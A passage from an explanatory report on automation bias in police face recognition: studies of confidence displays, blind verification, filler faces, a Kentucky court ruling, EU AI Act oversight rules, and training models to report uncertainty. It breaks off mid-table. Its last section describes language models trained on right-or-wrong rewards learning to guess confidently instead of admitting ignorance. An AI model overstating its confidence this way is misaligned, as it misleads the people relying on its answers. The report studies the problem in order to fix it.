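In those experiments, adding a similarity score to the verdict raised accuracy slightly more than the verdict alone did, but chance could explain the difference. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) looked for subtler effects in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* by letting people express degrees of certainty. Londoners recruited online rated 160 pairs of faces on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely the same", judging each pair first without help and then with it. As help, 54 people saw a score from 0 to 1 and were told that anything above 0.5 meant a match, while 56 others saw the word "match" or "mismatch". Only 16 pairs were mismatches, as in a passport check, where few travellers carry someone else's document.

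Both kinds of help improved people's ability to tell matches from mismatches by about the same amount. But within the first quarter of the task, people who saw only verdicts became more inclined to answer "match", which made them more likely to miss the rare mismatches. Nine in ten of the verdicts they saw were "match", with no indication of whether the match was strong or marginal.

Scores also affected how much people changed their confidence. For pairs that showed the same person, the correlation between the score and the change in confidence was 0.68 among people who saw scores and close to zero among those who saw verdicts. People who saw scores changed their confidence a lot when the score was far from the software's threshold and only a little when it was close, while those who saw verdicts became just as confident about marginal pairs as about clear ones.

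This favours scores over verdicts, but the software made no errors on these faces, so the experiment could not show whether a marginal score helps people catch a false match. Mueller and colleagues also gave people a scale with a meaningful midpoint, whereas police software often displays a number without showing the threshold, so an officer can't tell whether 93% is marginal.

### Changing confidence in cockpits and combat

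Military and aviation researchers began studying displayed confidence much earlier. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator, where a neural network advised them on handling ice buildup. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. Pilots who saw the changing confidence had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

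This is some of the best evidence that showing confidence can improve decisions, since the participants were professionals and the researchers measured what they did rather than what they felt. But an analyst who confirms a face and forwards the name may never hear whether the match was right, and so has less opportunity to reverse a bad decision than a pilot, who learns within seconds whether the aircraft is responding.

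Soldiers face a problem closer to a watchlist search. A combat identification device sends a signal to a target and waits for a friendly transponder to reply. If none does, it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands simulated this with 24 participants in *Trust in and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). They varied how reliable the device's reports were and told half the participants the figures. This half adjusted their decisions more appropriately to each level. Participants who trusted the device more also relied on it more, but their reliance had no clear link with how reliable they believed it to be.

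Carragher and Hancock found no such benefit from telling people how accurate the software was. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. Volunteers matching faces can check each verdict against the two pictures, which gives them some idea of the software's quality without an accuracy figure. A soldier looking at an indistinct target has little to check an "unknown" verdict against. If so, an accuracy figure should be most useful to officers who cannot see the underlying evidence, such as those who receive a name by radio.

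Automation bias may not fall steadily as people gain experience with AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security scenario. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore lead sceptics to trust the software too much, but the study doesn't establish this. It compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training some of them, and its participants were members of the public.

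### Trust moves more easily than accuracy

A confidence display could change how much people trust a system without improving their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration...* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked participants to predict people's incomes from details such as education and occupation, with help from a model. When the model's confidence was displayed, participants relied on it more for high-confidence predictions and less for the others, but their decisions did not become more accurate overall. The researchers suggested that participants had too little information that the model lacked to improve on its low-confidence predictions.

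Later studies have given mixed answers, and some provide weaker evidence than their summaries suggest. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images with a model that was right 81% of the time. They state in the abstract that high confidence scores substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance. But when the model was at least 90% confident, trust rose by only about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.169). Low confidence had clearer effects, with clinicians trusting the model less, agreeing with it less and taking longer to decide.

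The evidence of over-reliance in that study is that diagnostic accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points when the confidence score was high. The drop was statistically significant, but all the clinicians saw the version without confidence scores first, and the images differed between versions. Fatigue or harder images could explain such a small drop. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a low score makes professionals more cautious.

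Chen and colleagues found nearly the reverse of Zhang's result. In their experiment, 18 of the 108 participants saw the AI's confidence alongside their own. This group's accuracy rose significantly, but its trust in the system did not. Five other groups saw different kinds of support, such as text explanations. The researchers compared each group only with its own earlier performance, so the result does not show that confidence levels worked better than the alternatives. With 18 people in each group, such a difference would also have been hard to detect.

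*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of the information around it, and found no gain from showing probabilities. In the first study, 27 people had to work out the missing picture in visual puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and stayed at about that level when they then saw an explanation. Their confidence stayed flat after the answer but rose after the explanation, even though the explanation hadn't made them more accurate.

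In the second study, 100 people solved similar puzzles under five conditions, with an AI that was right on six puzzles in ten. People without help got 24.6% right. Those who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else they saw. The group that also saw a probability for every option had the highest accuracy, but the differences between the four groups with AI help could easily have arisen by chance. This group rated its display clearer than the groups that saw explanations rated theirs, so asking analysts which display they prefer would have been a poor way to choose one.

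The third study used logic questions from an American law school entrance test, with 80 people and an AI that was again right 60% of the time.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

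Probabilities appear to have made people more sceptical in general. They corrected somewhat more of the AI's errors but also rejected somewhat more of its right answers, so there was no net gain. People who saw the language model's explanations improved on both measures, and were the only group to do better than the AI alone. The same kind of explanation had not improved accuracy on the visual puzzles, where people who saw it corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors. A reader can follow a verbal argument and find the faulty step, but a fluent description of a picture is harder to check. In this respect, message triage probably resembles the logic questions, and face matching probably resembles the visual puzzles.

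### When a person can add something

The two columns of the logic study determine how well a person and a machine do together. If the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person accepts a share *g* of its right answers and corrects a share *r* of its wrong ones, then

joint accuracy = *ag* + (1 − *a*)*r*.

For people who saw only the AI's answer, this gives 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 48.5%, as in the table. A person working with the AI does better than the AI alone only if they correct its errors more often than they replace its right answers with wrong ones, so (1 − *a*)*r* must exceed *a*(1 − *g*).

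It is very difficult for people to improve on accurate software. The best software in Carragher and Hancock's experiments was right on 82 pairs and wrong on two. Someone who corrected both errors but overruled three correct verdicts would have done worse than the software. People who are right about three-quarters of the time on their own cannot be that accurate by judging every pair afresh. They need to know which verdicts to doubt, and this is the argument for showing confidence.

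Even an accurate confidence display helps only if analysts judge the doubtful cases better than the software does, which researchers call complementarity. Suppose software compares 1,000 pairs of faces and displays an accurate confidence score for each. It gets 99% of 900 clear pairs right and 60% of 100 doubtful ones, for a total of 951. If analysts judge 75% of the doubtful pairs correctly, referring those pairs to them raises the total to 966. If they judge only 50% correctly, the total falls to 941, however well they would have done on the clear pairs.

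Faces meet this condition only partly, because people and software tend to do badly on the same ones. Carragher and Hancock compared a network's similarity scores with how often people judged each pair correctly. For two pictures of the same person, the correlation was 0.56, so people often misjudged the pairs that the network scored lowest. For pictures of different people, it was only −0.27, so people did slightly worse on pairs that the network scored as more similar. Mueller and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.5 for matching pairs, but had too few mismatched pairs to measure that correlation well.

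The weaker link for pairs of different people could help anyone the software mistakes for a suspect, since a person may notice a difference that the software missed. But these were ordinary pairs of strangers. A search of millions of photographs selects the most similar strangers it can find, and people may be much worse at telling those apart.

Research on other tasks suggests that the benefit of a model's help can depend heavily on which cases reach a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system had referred to people because its model had low confidence. The model would have been right on only 46. Help based on the model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on those 46 questions and by 5.3 points on the 76 where the model was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The paper treats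 this as a test of over-reliance, but there was no sign that the help made people less accurate when the model was wrong. The help mostly failed to improve people's answers on those questions, where the system needed them to correct the model.

Skilled people may make both mistakes much less often. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with advice from AI systems. They failed to adopt correct advice 3.9% of the time when it would have helped, and abandoned a right answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. These rates are far below those for the diabetes questions. Teams made both mistakes much more often when sources agreed on a wrong answer. When one AI backed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take the correct advice 64.5% of the time. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up more than 10% of their right ones.

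Police should be careful with corroboration for the same reason. If two face recognition systems return the same person, the second match may add as little evidence as the restaurant manager's choice of Dillon from the lineup, even though an officer will naturally find the agreement convincing.

### From volunteers to working analysts

Most of these experiments used untrained volunteers who were paid a few pounds and whose errors harmed nobody. Working analysts may not do better, because a job that involves comparing faces does not guarantee skill at it. Carragher and Hancock describe a 2015 study by White and colleagues in which commercial software drew lists of eight lookalikes from a database of millions. Participants found the right person in 45% of the lists that included that person, and correctly rejected 45% of the lists that did not. Passport officers who used such software daily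 made errors on more than half the lists, as did students. Specialist facial examiners are reliably better and tend to be slower to declare a match.

Many police users are not specialists. According to a US government audit that Stewart and Kukucka cite, only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Expertise does not necessarily protect against bias either. In another study they cite, misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it influenced students. The results from the 23 fingerprint examiners also suggest this. However, the sixteen British officials in the tabletop exercise treated AI-derived intelligence with more suspicion than other intelligence, so seniority and time to deliberate may make people more inclined to dismiss it.

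The mix of cases in an experiment also affects the errors people make, because people stop expecting mismatches when they are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which people missed a quarter of mismatches when these made up half of all pairs, and nearly half when they made up a tenth. Mismatches are also rare at a passport desk. A street watchlist can instead produce many false alerts and few true ones, which may make officers dismissive of alerts (the cry wolf effect). None of the face experiments above reproduced that mix, so they are weak evidence about whether officers on a given street will more often accept false alerts or dismiss true ones.

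Few experiments could measure both how often people choose the wrong person from a candidate list and how often they miss the right one. Stewart and Kukucka never included the right person, so following a high score was always a mistake. The software in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues made no errors, so participants were always right to follow it. Howard and colleagues included matching and non-matching pairs, with labels of both kinds, but the labels were no more accurate than a coin toss. An experiment that applies to police searches needs realistic software errors, lists with and without the right person, and consequences that participants care about.

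Some results recur despite these weaknesses. A machine's verdict, score or ranking shifts what people see or decide, even when it is meaningless. People assisted by a very accurate machine usually do better than they would alone but worse than the machine alone. Displaying the machine's confidence changes how sure people feel, or how cautiously they act, more reliably than it improves their accuracy.

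The studies conflict on whether displaying confidence improves decisions. It helped the pilots and apparently the people planning meals, but not those predicting incomes or solving puzzles. The pilots could see whether their action had worked, and that may matter more than the design of the display. Small groups probably also contribute to the conflict, because a study with about 20 people per group can easily miss a real benefit or exaggerate one that arose by chance.

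The evidence conflicts on whether to show analysts similarity scores, partly because the experiments measured different things. Random scores made faces look more alike, while real scores helped people hold back on marginal matches. The first result shows that people use scores, but it does not prove that using a genuine score is a mistake, since anyone who believes a score is informative should let it influence the final decision. The influence does harm when the analyst's comparison is supposed to be independent. If a score of 98 makes two faces look more alike, and the analyst then reports that they look alike, the next person in the chain will count the same evidence twice.

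## Working procedures that protect the analyst's own judgement

Analysts can keep their comparison independent of the software by making it before they see the score. Forensic laboratories developed similar procedures because outside information changes expert judgements. In a 2006 study by Itiel Dror and David Charlton, fingerprint examiners reversed 17% of their own earlier decisions after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Few researchers have tested these procedures on police face searches, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks.

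### Judging first, then seeing the score

Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure that fixes the order in which an examiner receives information. Facts that don't bear on the comparison never reach the examiner. Facts that are relevant but could bias the comparison arrive late, and the file shows when. For a face search, the steps could be:

1. The analyst studies the probe image alone and notes its quality and any distinctive features.
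2. The analyst compares it with each candidate, without scores, names or criminal records, and records a verdict and a degree of certainty.
3. The software locks that entry and then reveals its score.
4. The analyst may change the verdict but must give a reason, and both versions stay in the file.

The first step stops the analyst from noticing only those features of a blurred face that a candidate happens to share.

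Experiments suggest that having analysts judge before they see the software's output preserves their first judgement but does less to protect their final one. The Londoners whom Mueller and colleagues tested judged each pair of faces before seeing the output, and they still benefited from it. The people planning meals for diabetes also answered first, but they gave up 46% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka recommend the procedure but accept that revealing the score later may not prevent bias. The first judgement still lets a supervisor see how much the software influenced the verdict, for example when "probably not him" becomes "match" after a score of 93% appears.

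Writing down a verdict takes perhaps a minute per face, which is trivial in a murder inquiry but too long when the person is walking past. It may also cause analysts to miss targets, because people who have committed to "no" can be slow to accept a correct "yes".

### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

A stricter version never shows the analyst the scores and puts the candidates in random order. Fingerprint specialists have proposed this for their own searches, and Stewart and Kukucka call it the most cautious approach for face searches. It keeps the analyst from favouring a candidate because the system ranked it first, but it can be expensive.

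An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each face needs 100 minutes to go through a shuffled list of 200, and finds the right person, if present, after about 50 minutes on average. With sharp photographs, good software nearly always puts that person first in a ranked list. An analyst who stopped after 50 faces on the shuffled list would miss the right person three times in four. Long lists also make people less accurate, according to a 2018 study by Rebecca Heyer and colleagues.

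It is therefore better to shorten the list before shuffling it. If the software keeps only the six highest-scoring candidates above a threshold, the whole comparison takes three minutes. The scores still determine who gets on the list, and the analyst loses only the ranking.

Hiding criminal records during the comparison has almost no downside, since investigators can consult them later. Some personal details rule a candidate out, such as having been in prison on the day of the crime. A colleague can check for those and remove the candidate before the analyst sees the list.

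Stewart and Kukucka also borrow two rules from research on eyewitness lineups. Analysts should be told that the person may not be on the list, and should see candidates one at a time, so that they don't just choose the closest of several wrong faces. In lineup research, showing faces one at a time has reduced both correct and mistaken choices, and psychologists still disagree about whether it makes witnesses more accurate or only more cautious.

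### A second person who does not know the first answer

In blind verification, a second qualified person repeats the comparison without learning what the first concluded. If both confirm the match, the case goes forward. If they disagree, a third person can decide, or the agency can treat the match as unconfirmed.

The watchlist example, with nine true alerts and 100 false ones, shows what a second check could achieve. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, volunteers who saw no label accepted 70% of true matches and 19% of false ones. Suppose reviewers do the same, and officers stop only people whom every reviewer confirms.

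| Reviewers | Targets confirmed | Innocent people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6.3 of 9 | 19 of 100 |
| Two, making unrelated errors | 4.4 of 9 | 3.6 of 100 |
| Two, the second always agreeing with the first | 6.3 of 9 | 19 of 100 |

The independent check prevents about 15 wrongful stops and loses about two targets. Using the earlier weights of 20 units for a false stop and 100 for a miss, it reduces total harm by about 119 units. The second reviewer must look at the 25 faces that the first confirmed, so the check is worthwhile only if the burden of each look is less than about 4.7 units. At five units, the figure used earlier for referrals, the added burden would slightly exceed the reduction in harm. The check would clearly be worthwhile if a false alert led to an arrest rather than a brief stop.

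Real reviewers will fall somewhere between the second and third rows, because the same lookalike can fool both of them. Blinding removes only the errors that come from knowing a colleague's answer. It also fails if the second reviewer receives only confirmed matches and can therefore infer the first verdict. A supervisor can prevent this by mixing in some cases that the first reviewer rejected, although this requires more comparisons.

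### Known-innocent faces

Most of the faces in a police lineup belong to fillers, people the police know to be innocent, so when a witness picks the wrong person, the mistake is often obvious. A candidate list has no fillers, so whoever the analyst picks becomes a suspect. John Wixted and Gary Wells have compared lineups without fillers to "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer".

An agency can add fillers to the candidate list, such as similar-looking people who died before the crime. Suppose a list contains five candidates and five equally similar fillers, and the person sought is absent. An analyst who picks someone anyway will pick a filler about half the time. If analysts pick fillers in four of every 100 such searches, they are probably picking innocent candidates in about four more. When an analyst picks a filler, the supervisor also has reason to treat that analyst's judgement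 of that picture as unreliable.

Good fillers are hard to find because far fewer people have a conclusive alibi than appear in a police database. If the fillers resemble the probe less than the candidates do, analysts will seldom choose them and the agency will underestimate its errors. Five extra faces also add two and a half minutes to the search, at the pace assumed above. An analyst who picks a filler when the right person is on the list has missed a target. Stewart and Kukucka propose fillers for face searches but did not test them.

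### Prompts that force a pause

Some interfaces slow people down before they can accept a machine's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people choosing ingredients for healthier meals. One design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them click to request it, and the third made them wait for it. Compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice but did not stop it. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants rated the most helpful designs worst.

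Pausing for 30 seconds on each of the 109 watchlist alerts would take about 55 minutes in total, shared across a team. But a person walking at normal speed covers about 40 metres in 30 seconds, so a pause works better just before an analyst forwards a name or requests a warrant than when an alert sounds.

The content of the prompt probably matters too. Staff who see "Are you sure?" many times a day will learn to click through it. The clinicians who had ticked a box about withheld predictions still misread them. A prompt that asks for the most noticeable difference between the two faces is harder to answer without looking at them.

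### Training with feedback

David White and colleagues found in *Feedback Training for Facial Image Comparison* (2014) that people can get better at comparing faces if they learn after each attempt whether they were right. The improvement carried over to new faces shown without feedback, but mainly among people who had started with low scores. Research on professional courses is less encouraging. Stewart and Kukucka, citing a 2019 study by Alice Towler and colleagues, report that the benefits of training are small and inconsistent.

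Analysts rarely learn from ordinary casework whether a match was correct, since an arrest shows only that a detective agreed with it. Training therefore needs practice pairs with known answers. Some pairs should come with wrong verdicts from the software, including confident ones, so that analysts learn what its mistakes look like.

Training mostly takes staff time, and many agencies have not set that time aside. Untrained users at seven US government agencies ran nearly 60,000 face searches, according to an audit that Stewart and Kukucka cite. They also warn that being accurate does not make a person resistant to bias, since bias mostly works outside a person's awareness. An analyst who does well on practice pairs should therefore still make the first comparison without seeing the classifier's score.

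### When to show the score

Permanently hiding a calibrated score from the analyst discards evidence. Suppose the software gives two candidates probabilities of 60% and 5%, and an analyst who has not seen these figures judges that each is the person in the probe image. At the acceptance rates used above, that verdict multiplies the odds by 70/19, or about 3.7, which raises the probabilities to 85% and 16%. An analyst who never saw the scores would consider the two candidates equally strong, although only the first is above the 17% threshold for a stop.

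Showing the score first causes a different problem. If the analyst sees "60%" and simply agrees, the probability is still 60%, but a detective who believes that the software and the analyst reached the same answer separately will think it is 85%. Most influence is weaker than this. The "same person" labels that Howard and colleagues showed volunteers reduced the multiplier only from 3.7 to 2.9, which gives 81%. A small influence on the analyst is tolerable, but the file should not present a copied verdict as confirmation.

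These calculations assume that people and software make unrelated errors. Both tend to have trouble with the same faces, so the analyst's agreement adds somewhat less evidence than calculated.

People who want to hide scores from analysts are protecting the comparison, while those who want to show them are thinking of the final decision, so an agency can meet both concerns by hiding the scores until the analyst has finished the comparison. A 2018 study led by Jonathon Phillips of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supports this approach. Forensic examiners rated difficult pairs of faces without seeing any algorithm's output, and the researchers combined the ratings afterwards. One examiner's ratings combined with the best algorithm's were more accurate than two examiners' ratings combined.

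Delayed disclosure is therefore a good default when there is time for it, although the right order depends on the task. It works best if someone other than the analyst, such as a supervisor, combines the score with the recorded verdict, because the analyst then has no opportunity to abandon a sound judgement.

| Task | What the person judges first | When the score appears |
|---|---|---|
| Live alert in the street | A visible feature, such as a scar | At once, as a calibrated probability |
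| Queue of flagged messages | The text, in a shuffled batch from the top of the queue | After a verdict on each message |
| Investigation lasting days | The faces, compared by two people working blind | After both have recorded verdicts |
| Any task with an uncalibrated score | The evidence itself | Never, except to shorten the list |

Hiding the probability during a live alert achieves little. The officer already knows that the software found a match, so this conceals only how weak the match might be. An officer with half a minute to decide is better off knowing that seven in ten such alerts are wrong. In a week-long investigation, by contrast, a blind comparison delays the case by minutes and could prevent months of work on the wrong person.

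### Evidence that the software did not choose

Even in a perfect blind comparison, the analyst examines the same two pictures as the software. If an innocent man closely resembles the offender, the software, the analyst and the second reviewer may all be wrong for the same reason. Corroboration has to come from evidence that could contradict the match if the software had picked the wrong person.

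A witness who sees the software's choice in a lineup often fails this test, as happened when the restaurant manager identified Robert Dillon. The strength of an identification depends on how often witnesses pick innocent suspects. Suppose a face search leaves a 30% chance that a man is the offender, and witnesses pick the real offender from a lineup 60% of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, the identification multiplies the odds by six and raises the probability to 72%. If they pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it multiplies the odds by only 1.2 and raises the probability to 34%.

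Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023 after a face search and a photo lineup. In a brief in her case, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based solely on a search result is inherently suggestive. Police could make lineups that follow a face search fairer by choosing fillers who resemble the offender as closely as the suspect does, perhaps from the same search results, provided they know those people are innocent.

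Phone location, bank records, work rosters and licence plate readers provide better corroboration because none of them depends on the man's face. But they take longer to obtain, sometimes need their own warrant, and occasionally fail to confirm a true match. An investigator should write down in advance what result would count against the suspect, because a search that can only support the case does not test it.

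Witnesses can also influence the analyst. In a 2009 experiment by Steve Charman and colleagues, mock investigators compared suspects with a composite picture of an offender. They saw the most likeness in whichever suspect two eyewitnesses had supposedly named, although the researchers had chosen that suspect at random. Analysts should therefore finish comparing faces before they hear what witnesses said.

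Independent checks are useless if unfavourable results are withheld. On November 30, 2026, Dillon's lawyers filed a proposed new version of their complaint. It alleges that the judge who signed the warrant never saw contradictory face recognition findings or the plate reader results described in the earlier version (Torpey, 2026, *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*). These allegations have not been proven, but a warrant form could require officers to list every search they ran and what each one returned. This would take a few minutes and leave less room for selective reporting.

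### The ruling in Kentucky

In November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime, according to ID Tech's summary of a Reuters report. The case is a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, over Osorio's 2024 arrest for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

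The judge was deciding whether to dismiss the case, and at that stage courts assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true. No court has found that Kilmer relied only on the match, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The judge also refused, for now, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer had argued that the law on this point was not clearly established. One district judge's decision does not bind other courts, and further evidence or an appeal could change the outcome.

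The ruling is also narrow in substance. It concerns an arrest with no corroboration, whereas police in many of the known wrongful arrests also had a witness who picked the suspect from a lineup. Those cases depend on the harder question of whether the second piece of evidence was independent of the first. One passage of the ruling is still relevant to them, because the judge saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had given "a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

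A written rule against relying on the match alone was apparently not enough. Osorio's complaint says the Florence police already treated face recognition only as a source of leads. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers police departments a model policy stating that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Such a policy would be harder to ignore if officers could not submit a warrant application in the software without entering a separate piece of evidence. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

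### European duties of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these safeguards a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include most remote biometric identification systems. Under *Article 14* (European Commission), developers must supply each system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias.

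Making analysts aware of this bias is a weak remedy, because it mostly affects them without their noticing. The Act does not require anyone to hide or delay a score, or to record the analyst's judgement beforehand. A developer might try to meet the duty with an on-screen warning, but withholding the score until the analyst has answered would serve the duty's purpose better.

The rule on biometric matches bars the organisation using the system from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Separately" suggests that each person must make their own comparison, but the article does not require the second person to be unaware of the first verdict or of the score. A recital, which guides interpretation of the Act, allows one of the two to be the system's operator and allows an automatic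 log to serve as the record of the checks. Two officers who had both seen a score of "93%" could therefore probably comply, with little of the protection that blind verification offers.

The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Police are therefore not exempt automatically, but the exception covers agencies whose mistakes can lead to someone being jailed. For searches of recorded footage, Article 26 gives some protection even where the two-person check does not apply. It bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output, much as the Kentucky judge did for arrests.

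None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. The delay covers the whole block of high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 26, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. For the class of systems that includes biometric identification, the requirements now take effect on December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until then, the double check is optional unless national law or an agency's own rules require it.

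## Training models to report their uncertainty

Holding back a score until an analyst has judged the evidence is worthwhile only if the score is informative. A calibrator can improve a finished system's scores without changing the system, but developers can also train the system itself to report better probabilities. Most recent work on this concerns language models, which an agency might use to triage messages or summarise files. The training experiments described below used trivia, mathematics, computer code, news forecasts and medical exam questions rather than surveillance data, so applying their results to watchlists or threat messages is an extrapolation.

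### Why ordinary training produces overconfidence

Developers usually train a classifier with a penalty of −ln *q* for each training case, where *q* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. Raising *q* from 90% to 99% on a case the classifier already gets right cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. This incentive leads to the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues measured in neural networks. The penalty itself is sound, but applying it repeatedly to labelled cases that the network has already learned makes the network overconfident.

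Calibration-aware losses discourage extreme probabilities during training. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% with, say, 95%, and the target of 0% with 5%. The focal loss shrinks the penalty on cases that the classifier already gets right. Both can curb overconfidence, but the report that minimizes the expected loss is generally not the true probability. With the focal loss at its usual setting, that report is about 54% when the true probability is 60%. With the smoothed targets above, it is 0.05 + 0.9*p* for a true probability *p*, so a passer-by with a 0.1% chance of being on a watchlist would get 5.1%. An agency that buys a network trained this way still has to calibrate it.

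Language models become overconfident for another reason, which is how reinforcement learning scores their answers. A model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tests used to compare models have the same flaw. If "I don't know" also scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. Nine of the ten influential tests reviewed in the paper gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The paper also reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

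In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses *L* and "I don't know" scores 0, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*), so with a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. They put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and told them the scoring. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

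An agency that ranks suppliers by accuracy gives developers a reason not to train models to report their uncertainty, since it would pick a version that guesses over one that abstains. When researchers made Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed, its accuracy on the ordinary questions fell from 71% to 61%, but its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 under scoring that deducted a point for each error.

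The same work shows that a model that has only learned to predict text tends to make up answers about facts that appeared only once in its training data, such as an obscure person's birthday. Most people in an agency's files are similarly obscure, so a model that answers from memory instead of the file is unreliable about them.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards candour

Suppose a match has a true probability *p* of being correct and the system reports *q*. The Brier loss is (1 − *q*)² if the match is correct and *q*² if it is not, so the expected loss is

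*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The reported probability affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p*. If the true probability is 60%, reporting 60% gives an expected loss of 0.24, and reporting 95% gives 0.24 + 0.35², or about 0.36.

The logarithmic rule assigns a loss of −ln *q* for a correct match and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Its expected loss has a slope of −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is also zero at *q* = *p*. Absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome, is a plausible rule that rewards exaggeration, as these expected losses for a true probability of 60% show.

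| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.36 | 1.23 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most near 0% and 100%, where nearly all surveillance probabilities lie. In the watchlist example, a system could simply give all 100,000 passers-by the base rate of 0.01%. A more useful system could give about 8% to the 109 people who trigger alerts and 0.001% to everyone else. Its Brier loss would be only 7% lower, but its logarithmic loss would be 57% lower. Training with the Brier rule therefore rewards a system only slightly for doing more than repeating the base rate. However, the logarithmic rule is very sensitive to wrong labels. If someone wrongly records a person given a probability of 0.001% as a target, that one entry adds 11.5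 to the total loss, about as much as 40 ordinary alerts.

### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to write an answer and a confidence *q*, and subtracted the Brier loss from the usual reward for a right answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

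The model's expected reward is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be correct and reports that answer's true probability. If it does so, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0.36 for one with a 60% chance, so training for calibration does not have to reduce accuracy.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Two-thirds of the questions lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The researchers then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar collections. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

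| Method | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
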